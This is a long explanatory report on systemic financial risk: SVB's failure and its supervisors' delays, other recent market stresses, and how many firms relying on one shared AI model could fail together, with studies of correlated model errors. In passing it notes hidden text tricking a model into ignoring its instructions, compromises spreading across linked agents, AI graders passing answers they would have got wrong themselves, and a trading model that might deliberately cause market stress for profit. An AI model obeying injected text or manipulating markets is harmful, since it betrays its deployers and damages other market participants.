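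The regulatory perimeter mattered in all three cases. The borrowers were outside bank supervision, but they had borrowed from banks, so bank supervisors could have asked Credit Suisse and its rivals about Archegos without any new law. The Financial Policy Committee, though, could not have ordered an LDI fund to borrow less, however much it knew. Breeden called for both better information and the power to act on it. Bloomberg's *BOE Calls for Tougher Global Regulation After UK Pensions Drama* reported her view that regulators must be able to see borrowing build up across the whole financial system, and that countries had made limited progress in dealing with it outside banks.

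Some of the pressure came from sensible rules within the regulated financial system. Central counterparties demand more margin when prices swing, which protects them but drains cash from everyone who trades through them. In The DESK's *CCPs’ micro-prudential framework can increase system wise risk level, Sarah Breeden says*, Breeden cites this as an example of a step that is prudent for one firm but can harm the system, and says it added to the stress in 2020.

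### Treasury bonds in April 2025 and private credit

In April 2025 President Trump announced large tariffs, and Treasury bond prices fell at a time when investors would normally have bought the bonds for safety. Hedgeweek reported that the gap between ten-year Treasury yields and the fixed rate on interest rate swaps had widened to 0.64 percentage points, the largest on record, and took this as a sign that basis trades were unwinding.

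April 2025 resembled March 2020 in that hedge funds had again borrowed heavily to exploit small price differences, and their lenders could again ask for more collateral. But the gap that Hedgeweek cited is a better measure of a different trade, in which funds combine Treasury bonds with swaps instead of futures. A record gap shows that those funds were losing money, but it does not show that basis traders were selling. Unlike in March 2020, the market calmed down without emergency purchases by the Federal Reserve, but Trump had paused most of the tariffs within days. April 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the market has become safer, because nobody knows what would have happened if the tariffs had stayed.

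Shortly before this, four economists had proposed that the Federal Reserve stand ready to take over basis trades in an extreme crisis, according to The DESK's *Central Banks should backstop hedge funds arbitraging the basis trade*. This could prevent a fire sale with much smaller purchases than in 2020. But unless hedge funds had to pay for the protection or accept limits on their borrowing, it would also encourage them to make the trade larger, which is the danger the Financial Stability Board warned about.

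Recent trouble in private credit looks more like Archegos. In September 2025 two American companies, the car lender Tricolor and the car parts maker First Brands, filed for bankruptcy. Both had borrowed from many lenders, and investigators examined whether they had pledged the same collateral to more than one lender. A bank or private credit fund can't detect double pledging by checking its own paperwork. It needs a register of claims that all the lenders use.

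These failures did not set off the kind of selling seen in 2020 or 2022, probably in part because private loans seldom trade. But that also means other lenders can't learn from market prices that their loans may have the same fault. They may find out only when a borrower needs to refinance.

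## The 2023 bank failures and the limits of foresight

The Federal Reserve and the state of California both supervised Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), and examiners could see its accounts, risk models and internal stress tests. It still failed in March 2023, from risks that bankers have long known about.

### Safe bonds and uninsured deposits

SVB served technology companies and the venture capital funds that invest in them. During the technology boom these customers raised large sums and left the money on deposit, so the bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. The government insures deposits only up to $250,000, and according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured. The bank put much of the money into long-dated bonds. In *Bank Oversight*, his Senate testimony as the Federal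 Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Barr (2023) said investments made up over 55% of the bank's assets at the end of 2022.

The bonds were very unlikely to default, but they lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. An invented ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth 100 when the market rate is 1.5%. If the market rate rises to 4%, buyers will pay only about 80. An owner who waits ten years still gets 100 back, so accounting rules let a bank keep such a bond on its books at cost if it intends to hold it to the end. An invented bank like SVB then has two quite different balance sheets:

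| | Bonds at cost | Bonds at market prices |
|---|---|---|
| Long-dated bonds | 55 | 46 |
| Other assets | 45 | 45 |
| Deposits | 92 | 92 |
| Capital | 8 | −1 |

If depositors stay and accept low interest, the bank collects its 55 in the end. If they leave, it has to sell bonds at market prices and can't repay everyone, which gives uninsured depositors a reason to run.

SVB had a measure that could have alerted its managers. It estimated how far the value of the bank's assets, minus the value of what it owed, would fall if rates rose. As a rough rule, a rise of one percentage point lowers the value of a fixed payment by 1% for every year until it is due. Assets of 100 that are due in six years on average would therefore lose 6. Deposits offset some of this loss, because cheap deposits are worth more to a bank when rates are high. If the bank assumes that deposits of 92 will stay for three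 years, the gain is 2.8 and the net loss is 3.2. If it assumes five years, the gain is 4.6 and the net loss is only 1.4, even though the bank holds the same bonds.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of its April 2023 review of the failure, describes such a change. SVB had breached its limit on this measure on and off since 2017, and in April 2022 it lengthened the assumed life of its deposits. It also removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates, because its managers were more worried about rates falling. At the end of August, its own stress test showed it was about $18 billion short of the liquid assets it would need in a 30-day crisis. In October it changed two assumptions, which reduced the modelled need by about $13 billion.

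### The run

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds, at a loss of $1.8 billion after tax, and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of capital. Depositors took this as a sign of distress. On 9 March they withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day, which together came to about 85% of its deposits. California's bank regulator closed it on 10 March. By comparison, Washington Mutual's depositors withdrew $19 billion over 16 days before it failed in 2008.

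SVB might have borrowed from the Federal Reserve's discount window, which lends to banks against collateral. But it had pledged little collateral there, had not tested the process in 2022, and could not move its bonds in time. The Federal Reserve thought better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly.

Barr's more convincing explanation for the run is that the same venture capital funds had invested in many of the depositors, so thousands of separate accounts behaved almost like one. He also pointed to social media, telling senators that talk of a run had surged there. A later analysis by the consultancy Charles River Associates found no evidence that this talk had started or sped up the run, and The Tribune reports that 96% of the discussion came after the failure had become inevitable.

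### What supervisors had noted

The Federal Reserve's supervisors had noticed many of the weaknesses:

| Date | What supervisors noted or did |
|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | Each annual examination found problems with interest rate risk, but examiners passed these on only as advice or in conversation |
| November 2021 | Six formal findings on liquidity management |
| May 2022 | Three findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
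| August 2022 | The first downgrades since 2017, though liquidity was still "satisfactory" |
| November 2022 | A finding that the bank's interest rate models were unreliable |
| February 2023 | Staff named SVB to the Federal Reserve's board as an example of a bank with significant risks |
| March 2023 | The bank failed with 31 findings open, about three times as many as similar banks |

The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review gives several reasons why this did not lead to action. A team of about eight had supervised SVB when it was a smaller bank and rated it satisfactory. A team of 20 took over in 2021 and soon found basic faults, but hesitated to contradict a rating that was only months old. The bank was also profitable, which supervisors took as a sign that weak risk management was doing little harm. They postponed a full examination of interest rate risk until the third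 quarter of 2023. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had the authority to change SVB's ratings, but in practice it sought consensus with the board's staff in Washington. Supervisors spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems, and had not finished it when the bank closed.

The findings were mostly about procedures. Early in 2023 supervisors were still criticizing how SVB managed its liquidity rather than how little it had. Michelle Bowman, now the vice chair for supervision, said in a speech that none of the 54 formal findings SVB received from 2019 until it failed addressed its core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. She presumably considered the November 2022 finding to be about the bank's models.

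The 2023 review also blamed politics. After Congress relaxed the law in 2018, the Federal Reserve raised the size at which banks face closer supervision, which delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Staff said they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that a second review, by the firm Starling Advisory Group, blamed the delays on a longstanding culture of risk aversion rather than on the new rules or any directive from Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor.

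Both reviews are open to question. The Federal Reserve's own staff wrote the first in about seven weeks, and Barr, who led it, wanted stricter rules. The Federal Reserve has not published the second in full, and Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to Starling's connections to Quarles. Under the old rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and would have had to respond. The old capital rules would have revealed much less, lowering its reported capital by $1.9 billion, because they counted losses only on bonds the bank was prepared to sell. According to The Tribune, SVB's total losses on bonds exceeded its capital. Both reviews found that supervisors had the information and were slow to act on it.

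### A systemic risk that was on no list

SVB was not on the list of globally important banks. Barr (2023) told the Senate in May that it had not been extremely large, highly connected or essential to the financial system. Yet its failure frightened depositors at other banks, and Signature Bank in New York suffered a run and failed on 12 March. Depositors could ask whether their own bank had similar bond losses and similarly nervous customers, and few needed to know whether it had lent to SVB. The Basel score doesn't measure bond losses or how nervous a bank's customers are.

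The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund the least, which can leave uninsured depositors with losses. The law makes an exception for failures that threaten the financial system. On 12 March the Treasury secretary approved this exception for both banks, and the FDIC guaranteed all their deposits. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) cites an FDIC estimate that it absorbed $16.7 billion of losses that uninsured depositors would otherwise have borne.

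The Federal Reserve also began lending to banks for up to a year against the face value of safe bonds. For example, a bank could borrow 100 against a bond with a face value of 100 and a market value of 80. On 16 March, 11 banks deposited $30 billion in First Republic Bank. The *Joint Statement by the Department of the Treasury, Federal Reserve, FDIC* (2023) called this a sign of the banking system's resilience, but First Republic failed on 1 May.

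The GAO later concluded that guaranteeing the deposits had probably prevented further instability, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). That seems likely, since another bank had already failed, but nobody knows how far the runs would have spread. Officials had a weekend to decide, and a mistaken refusal could have done far more damage than an unnecessary guarantee.

Credit Suisse was on the list of globally important banks and still needed a rescue. Years of scandals and management errors had driven clients away, and FINMA (2023), the Swiss supervisor, found that their withdrawals had put the bank at risk of immediate insolvency. The Expert Group on Banking Stability, which reviewed the case, said the American failures had accelerated the loss of confidence. Swiss lawmakers said the relief FINMA had granted the bank from a capital rule had helped it keep up a "guise of sufficient capitalization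 until the end" (Swissinfo, 2024). A FINMA study covering the period before the rescue had given the bank full marks for its plans for an orderly failure, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). Instead of letting it fail that way, the authorities rescued it with an emergency loan from the Swiss National Bank and a takeover by UBS, which the government pushed through on 19 March. FINMA has since asked for powers to impose fines and to intervene earlier.

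### Why crises are hard to foresee

SVB's examiners at least knew which bank to examine, but people who watch the whole system have to decide where to look, and they have few past crises to learn from. Suppose a country has a crisis in 4 years out of 100, and an indicator gives a warning before 80% of crises but also in 15% of ordinary years (these numbers are invented). In a century, it would correctly warn of about 3 crises and raise about 14 false alarms. Four crises are also too few to confirm the 80% figure, because an indicator that detected only half of all crises would still detect at least three out of four in almost a third of such centuries. Economists can add other countries to the sample, but then they have to assume that crises in different places and periods are alike.

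People also change their behaviour once a measure matters. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when authorities use it for control. SVB's changes to its models are an unusually clear example, because they lowered the reported risk without reducing the real risk. The same problem makes it hard to judge what other rules would have achieved. The Federal Reserve's estimate that SVB would have been 9% short of liquid assets assumes that the old rules would have applied to the bank. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that SVB might have limited its size or its foreign business to avoid them.

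Risk tends to grow where nobody measures it, because a bank that avoids the risks its supervisor measures may take on others instead. A common measure of how stable a bank's funding was compared its core deposits with its total assets. Core deposits excluded large fixed-term deposits and brokered deposits, but they included SVB's large uninsured accounts, which were therefore counted as stable. Safe bonds also seemed to solve the problem of the last crisis, in which banks had lost money on bad loans.

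A supervisor's own model can also be wrong for every bank at once. The Federal Reserve's main stress scenario for 2022 was a deep recession with short-term interest rates close to zero, so it did not test any bank for the rise in rates that soon followed. SVB was not yet part of the test, but it might have received a reassuring result if it had been. Supervisors also underestimated how fast a run could be. Early in 2023 they objected to SVB's assumption that many withdrawals would come only after the first month of a crisis. By one estimate, moving these withdrawals into the first month would have added at most $27 billion to that month's total. Depositors later withdrew more than $40 billion in a day.

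These are good reasons to distrust forecasts of when or how a crisis will start, but weaker excuses for missing a vulnerability. Calculating what a bond loses when rates rise by two percentage points does not require a sample of past crises. Before SVB failed, Federal Reserve staff had identified both falling bond prices and possible deposit withdrawals as risks, though they could not have known which week the bank's depositors would lose confidence.

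### Preparing for unnamed shocks

Many supervisors reply that they don't need to predict crises if banks can survive unforeseen shocks. In his May testimony, Barr called for humility about predicting losses and argued that stronger capital protects against risks "we may not fully appreciate today". The Federal Reserve's review also warned against designing reforms only for the events that brought down SVB.

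More capital helps whatever the cause of a loss, and other precautions are general too. A bank that has already pledged collateral to the central bank, and has practised borrowing against it, can borrow quickly in any run. Barr also proposed letting supervisors demand more capital or liquidity from a bank with poor risk management until it improves. They would need to show that the bank was badly run, but would not have to identify what would eventually hurt it.

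Automatic triggers could make supervisors less hesitant to act. American supervisors must take certain steps when a bank's capital falls below set levels, but SVB's capital still looked satisfactory while its other problems grew. GAO's *Bank Regulation*, a preliminary review of the failures, noted that regulators had considered triggers based on other warning signs but had not adopted them. Goodhart's observation suggests that banks would try to stay just short of setting off such triggers. Even so, a supervisor who wanted to wait after a trigger was set off would have to justify the delay.

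This approach still requires somebody to judge how large a shock banks should survive, because capital that could absorb any conceivable loss would make lending very expensive. SVB's losses at market prices exceeded its capital, so a modest increase in capital would still have left it with little or none. Preparing for unspecified shocks also requires a view of what could fail, such as a bank's capital, its funding or its ability to borrow quickly, but it doesn't require predicting the cause.

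### Banks in 2008 and in 2020 to 2023

Banks came through the shocks of 2020 to 2023 better than those of 2007 to 2009. The panic of March 2020 did not start with them. In May 2023, Barr counted three failures of large American banks and said the rest of the system had strong capital and liquidity. He was responsible for supervising many of those banks and had reason to be reassuring, but no wave of failures followed. The rescues were also harder on owners than many of those in 2008. SVB's shareholders lost their investments and its senior managers immediately lost their jobs, whereas in 2008 governments often put money into banks and left existing shareholders with part of their investment.

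However, each episode needed public support. In 2020 central banks bought bonds and governments supported the incomes of workers and businesses, and this income support prevented many of the loan defaults that bank capital is meant to absorb. In 2023 the American authorities guaranteed deposits, and the Treasury backed the Federal Reserve's new lending programme with up to $25 billion, according to Mondaq's *Treasury, Federal Reserve and FDIC Take Actions to Protect Bank Depositors*. Banks were to repay the insurance fund's losses through a levy, so taxpayers did not bear them directly. But depositors stayed calm partly because the government had stepped in.

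None of these episodes exposed banks to loan losses like those of 2008 without government support. They are fairly good evidence that extra capital makes banks less likely to spread a shock, but poor evidence that banks could withstand a severe one without that support. Governments are unlikely to test this, since they would have to withhold support during a panic.

The support may also change how banks and depositors behave in the next crisis. GAO noted in 2025 that protecting all deposits can give both less reason to manage risk. A company with $10 million in one bank may now worry less about the bonds that bank holds. But if the authorities hesitate in the next crisis, the company may withdraw its money even faster than SVB's customers did. Past runs are of little help in predicting whether it will stay or leave.

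## How one AI model can make many deployers fail together

Silicon Valley Bank's depositors held thousands of separate accounts, but many shared investors and withdrew their money at almost the same time. Organisations that build on the same foundation model may be linked in a similar way. A hospital, a lender and an airline that have no dealings with one another can still rely on the same model, and a fault in it would reach all three.

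### Deployers as banks and the model as their shared asset

Deployers that share one AI model are like banks that all hold the same asset, such as the mortgage securities of 2007. The model is their common exposure, and its failure corresponds to a fall in the asset's value.

The other ways in which banks hurt one another apply less well to users of one AI model. A bank that sells securities lowers their price for every other holder, but a hospital that stops using a model leaves it just as accurate for the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) modelled traders whose AI systems receive similar signals. Similar signals alone made prices more volatile, but losses were amplified only when the AI predictions also affected the values they were meant to forecast. They estimate that AI makes extreme losses in financial markets 18% to 54% larger. But they inferred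 how many investors use AI from how similar their holdings had become, so the estimate partly assumes what it is supposed to measure. Hospitals are not linked by a market price, so a fault could affect them all without being amplified in this way.

Different models can also fail alike. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes between the risk from one widely used model and the risk that several models share a weakness because developers trained them on similar data. The paper also criticises the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, for defining "systemic risk" narrowly. The Act's definition covers risks specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, and the law presumes that a model has such advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A smaller model might therefore not count, even if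 every hospital relied on it.

Four kinds of event could hit many deployers of one model:

- A common fault is in the model from the start. Suppose it misreads an abbreviation in patients' notes as the wrong drug. If the abbreviation turns up at a steady rate, the errors are spread over years and no hospital sees more than a few. They become a shock if something makes every hospital meet the fault at once, such as a new treatment whose notes are full of that abbreviation.
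- An attack that works everywhere exploits a weakness common to products built on the model. For example, text hidden in a document might trick the model into ignoring its instructions. The attacker chooses the moment.
- An update can change every deployment in the same hour. The new version may be better on average but worse at one task, and each deployer's tests describe the old version.
- An outage leaves deployers with no answers instead of wrong ones. They notice immediately, but those that no longer have staff who can do the work without the model all stop together.

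### A thousand deployers with identical records

Suppose 1,000 deployers use one model and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year (the numbers are invented). On average 10 fail each year. How far the total strays from 10 depends on the correlation between failures, written ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if either all the deployers fail or none do. For N deployers that each fail with probability p, and the same correlation between every pair:

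**variance of the number of failures = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]**

The part before the square bracket is the variance if failures are independent. The bracket multiplies it to account for each deployer's correlation with the N − 1 others. With independent failures, the variance is 9.9, so the standard deviation is about 3 and most years have between 4 and 16 failures. With a correlation of only 0.1, the variance is 9.9 × 100.9, or about 999, and the standard deviation is about 32.

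A larger number of deployers doesn't solve the problem. Dividing the number of failures by N gives the share of deployers that fail:

**variance of the failing share = p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]**

As N grows, (1 − ρ)/N shrinks to nothing but ρ stays. The standard deviation of the share therefore stops falling:

| Deployers | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
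| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.03% | 3.1% |

Even the correlation doesn't reveal what a bad year would look like. These two patterns both have an average of 10 failures and a correlation of 0.1:

| | Failures in an ordinary year | Failures in a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| A bad year comes once in 20 years | 3 | 147 |
| A bad year comes once in 100 years | 7 | 323 |

In both patterns, each deployer fails once a century on average and has a 90% chance of ten years without a failure, just as it would if failures were independent. Counting failures across all deployers might not help much either. In the pattern with the rarer disaster, someone who did this for ten years would probably see about 7 a year and conclude that the model was safer than it is.

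### The common-shock theorem

Sriram Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve's board proved a related result for AI agents, which are systems that take actions, such as sending payments, instead of only producing text. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, stress that the paper is preliminary and the views are their own. They write the harm from one agent as:

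**harm = a × J + ξ**

J is a shock common to all the agents, with size M with probability p and zero otherwise. The number a is the agent's exposure to the shock, and ξ is the harm from its own bad luck. Nagaraj and Lee assume that the agents' bad luck is independent across agents and of the shock, and that their average exposure approaches 1 as the number of agents grows.

They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average of the worst outcomes. If μ is the average harm from bad luck and the worst outcomes are the worst 5%, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches:

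**M × p / 0.05 + μ**

The formula holds as long as the chance of the shock is no more than 5%. For example, a shock might have a 1% chance each year of causing harm of 100, while bad luck adds harm of 1 on average. With very many agents, the harm from bad luck averages out to 1 every year. The worst five years in a hundred are then one year with harm of 101 and four with harm of 1, an average of 21. The average over all years is only 2, and without the shock both averages would be 1. Adding agents averages out the bad luck but doesn't reduce the harm from the shock. Nagaraj and Lee compare this to the formula behind some bank capital rules, in which defaults specific to one borrower average out across a large loan portfolio but the effect of a recession doesn't.

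The theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. If all agents face a common shock, averaging over them can't remove it. The likelihood and size of such a shock have to be estimated from data, and Nagaraj and Lee call their own numbers illustrative. They conclude that monitoring can't remove this part of the risk, so policy should limit dependence on any one model beforehand. For irreversible harm, this argument depends on review being too slow to stop the harmful action. That may be true of an agent that sends payments in seconds, but not of a hospital where a doctor checks the model's summary before prescribing.

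They treat a bad update as a common shock of this kind, but they consider an attack worse. An attacker's reward may grow with the number of agents built on the model, while the effort needed to find the weakness stays the same, so a widely used model is a more attractive target.

Agents that share tools or can reach one another's systems could also create contagion, which is missing between ordinary deployers. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of a random network, the size of an outbreak depends on the number of other agents each agent is linked to, multiplied by the chance that a compromise passes along a link. If the product is below 1, the outbreak dies out. If each agent has four links and half of them transmit the compromise, the product is 2 and a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the agents. Dividing the agents into ten isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one group to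 8% of all agents, but an attacker who could start one in every group would reach 80% again.

### Studies from 2021 to 2023

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a shock. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rely on its own recruiter or use a vendor's ranking, which is the same for every customer. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

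In an invented version, three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm, and a ranking is either correct or exactly reversed. Each recruiter is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. The algorithm is right 88% of the time. The average value of the person each firm hires is then:

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 5.48 | 5.48 |
| Only firm 1 uses the algorithm | 6.01 | 5.21 |
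| Both use the algorithm | 5.40 | 5.40 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and both end up worse off than if neither had. When the shared ranking is reversed, neither firm hires the best candidate. The best candidate goes unhired 12% of the time this way, compared with 4% when the firms use two independent recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on how the rankings go wrong, for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it leaves them worse off.

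The loss disappears if the algorithm is good enough. In the example, both firms do better by sharing it at 90% accuracy. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in another model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The loss also occurs only when deployers compete for the same people, so it doesn't apply to hospitals summarising their own patients' notes.

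In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems with common components fail the same individuals. They divided the observed rate at which all systems failed a person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently, so a result above 1 means failures cluster. In one set of experiments, they trained models for different tasks, such as predicting people's employment and health insurance, either on the same records or on separate records from the same source. Training on the same records generally led to more clustering, although the models' accuracy was nearly identical either way.

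Sharing a foundation model had a less consistent effect. On photographs of faces, failures clustered less among systems adapted from a foundation model than among systems trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the foundation model's broader training kept the systems from picking up quirks of the photograph collection. Failures clustered more when engineers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a final layer than when they retrained all of it. These models were small by today's standards, and many deployers now give a model instructions and documents without retraining it.

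Commercial AI products have also failed on the same inputs. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used records from 11 datasets, covering nine systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, with three systems for each task. On one dataset of spoken digits, the three speech systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors were independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. Joint failures were more common than independence predicts on all 11 datasets.

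Improvements mostly helped people whom another system already served correctly. When one of the three systems improved, on average only 10% of its new correct answers were on cases the other two had got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of its earlier errors. Customers whose speech none of the systems could recognize therefore gained little from the year's improvements.

But human experts can be just as prone to making mistakes on the same cases. Toups and colleagues also compared dermatology models with board-certified dermatologists and found that the doctors' right and wrong diagnoses clustered even more than the models' did. The models' results clustered more for darker skin than for lighter skin, while the doctors' did not. Replacing human judgement with a shared model may therefore replace one source of correlated errors with another, and a fair comparison has to measure both.

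### Language models from different providers

A deployer that worries about depending on one provider might switch to another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different the alternatives are. They used the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on a Stanford leaderboard (a public ranking of models), and those of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on another. They then looked only at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly, and asked how often the wrong answers were the same:

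| | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford leaderboard | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but on the Stanford leaderboard this added only about 2 percentage points after accounting for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect. A model one standard deviation more accurate than average shared about 5 percentage points more of its errors with other models, regardless of which company made them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. They note that Goel and colleagues, working separately in 2025, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

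Providers have since replaced these models with much better ones. If the pattern has continued, today's models make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes are common to several models.

Some of this agreement arises because some questions are harder for every model. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions. But if each model gets 95% right on an easy half of the questions and 65% right on a hard half, both will be wrong on 6.25% of questions overall, even though the models are unrelated. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, which can lead unrelated models to give the same one.

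Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed both leaderboards in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adjusting for difficulty. Most of the excess correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. Garg and Raghavan had both worked on the earlier research, Garg with Kim and Raghavan with Kleinberg.

Jo and colleagues warned against concluding that monoculture had disappeared. Nobody knows a question's true difficulty, so they had to estimate it from how many models got it wrong. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, these seemed almost unrelated, and the correlation between them appeared only after they added models from other companies. They could not tell whether the questions in the Stanford data were hard or the models shared a blind spot. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models fell into two groups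 that matched their developers better than their strengths in different subjects, so the researchers concluded that some monoculture was real.

The right remedy depends on why every model failed on the same case, though the reason may not matter to a deployer's customers. If the question is hard for all models, a second provider helps little, and a human might not do better. A second provider is more useful when one company has an outage or releases a bad update, because the other company's model usually keeps running as before. This is true even if the two models make the same mistakes.

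None of these studies measures ρ, the correlation in the example of 1,000 deployers. They compare answers to identical questions, while deployers receive different cases at different times. If two hospitals' models fail on the same kind of patient, the hospitals won't have a bad year together unless such patients arrive at both. A 60% agreement on wrong answers therefore can't be used as an estimate of ρ, which could be far lower, and no comparable figure exists for serious failures.

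### Prompts, data and human review

Deployers also use the same model differently. A bank and a hospital give it different instructions, documents and tools, and a fault in one kind of task may never affect the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) studied code from Kaggle, a site that runs data-science contests. AI coding assistants seem to have made programmers' style more uniform, while their ways of solving the problem stayed diverse. Programmers still varied in what they decided themselves, but the decisions they left to the assistant converged on common defaults, such as the number 42 as the starting point for random numbers. The protection that comes from differences between deployers could therefore shrink as they hand over more decisions to the model.

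The setting in which a model is used also matters. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), customers run by language models start out with an extreme preference for the same options. Whether that preference lasts depends on how prices, capacities and ratings respond. When a popular carrier fills up or raises its prices, some customers go elsewhere, but there is no similar correction when a model misreads a patient's notes.

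Human review can reduce both the number of failures and the correlation between them. In the pattern above, 323 of 1,000 deployers fail in the worst year of a century. If reviewers at each deployer independently catch 90% of the errors that would have become serious failures, only about 32 fail in that year, and the correlation drops from 0.1 to about 0.01. But reviewers may not be independent, because those who have seen the model do well for years may all have stopped checking carefully.

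A second AI model is a less reliable reviewer because it may accept an error it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues had language models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer.

### When a shared model does less harm

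A shared model that makes deployers fail together can still be better than separate systems if it fails much less often. Suppose 1,000 deployers could use separate systems that each fail independently in 1% of years, or one model that fails in 0.2% of years and causes all of them to fail at once. Over 500 years, the separate systems would cause about 5,000 failures, spread over many years. The shared model would cause about 1,000, all in the same year. The shared model is better unless each failure does more than five times as much harm when all the deployers fail together.

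Diversification among banks involved the same trade-off, and a double failure had to be more than ten times as harmful as a single one to outweigh the benefit. How much worse it is for systems to fail together will depend on what they are used for. If one hospital's system fails, nearby hospitals can take its patients unless their systems have failed too. If a thousand companies' marketing tools fail on the same day, the total harm is probably not much greater than if they had failed on different days.

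Kim and colleagues found the same tension when they simulated a job market using real CVs and language models from five companies. In the simulation, 20 firms each interviewed a quarter of the applicants. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, almost every applicant would have got at least one interview. When each firm instead used a randomly picked language model, about 20% of applicants got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. If every firm had used the same model, all the firms would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would have got no interviews.

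Yet a single model had advantages once each firm could hire only one person. The applicants who received offers got them from more firms and ended up in jobs they preferred. Being able to send many applications also gave applicants less of an advantage. Firms did worst with a single model chosen at random and best with the newest model from each AI company. The newest models made fewer mistakes than a random selection of models, although their mistakes were more alike.

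*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture makes some people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and warns against condemning it on the basis of a quick analogy with agriculture, where one disease can destroy a uniform crop. The banking analogy needs similar care because, although it shows how a shared dependence can turn small individual risks into a large joint one, it can't show whether the joint risk from a particular model is worse than the errors the model prevents.

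## How financial authorities treat AI models shared by many firms

Financial supervisors have a direct reason to worry about shared AI models, because the banks and funds they oversee use them. Since April 2025, Britain's Financial Policy Committee, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board and economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) have published assessments of the danger. They describe three main ways many firms could be harmed together: their models could make the same bad lending or trading decisions, a supplier they all use could stop working, or one cyberattack could hit them all. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks and weakest for bad decisions.

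### Lending and trading decisions

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) considers lenders that build their credit models from the same open-source components or data. An undetected error in these could lead all of them to underestimate the same risk and misprice the same kind of loan. When the loans went bad, several large banks would lose money together and cut back their lending. The report compares this to the mispricing of debt before 2008. Open-source software makes a bank less dependent on any one supplier, but it wouldn't protect banks from an error they all share.

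The committee was describing a possible failure and had no example of one. Its data came mostly from a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Firms reported that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. About half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. These figures show that firms were adopting AI cautiously, but they don't measure how many firms would make the same mistake.

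Bank staff also spoke to trading firms and hedge funds, which mostly built their own models and had found no single technique that was best at everything. In July 2026 the Bank of England reported that trading firms used the more autonomous kinds of AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance. The committee is therefore worried about a future in which many firms let similar models trade for them. The models might build up the same positions and sell them at the same time. A model might also learn that market stress is profitable and try to cause it. When the IMF asked market participants in 2024 about the risks of generative AI, they mentioned herding and market concentration most often, but their answers only show what they fear.

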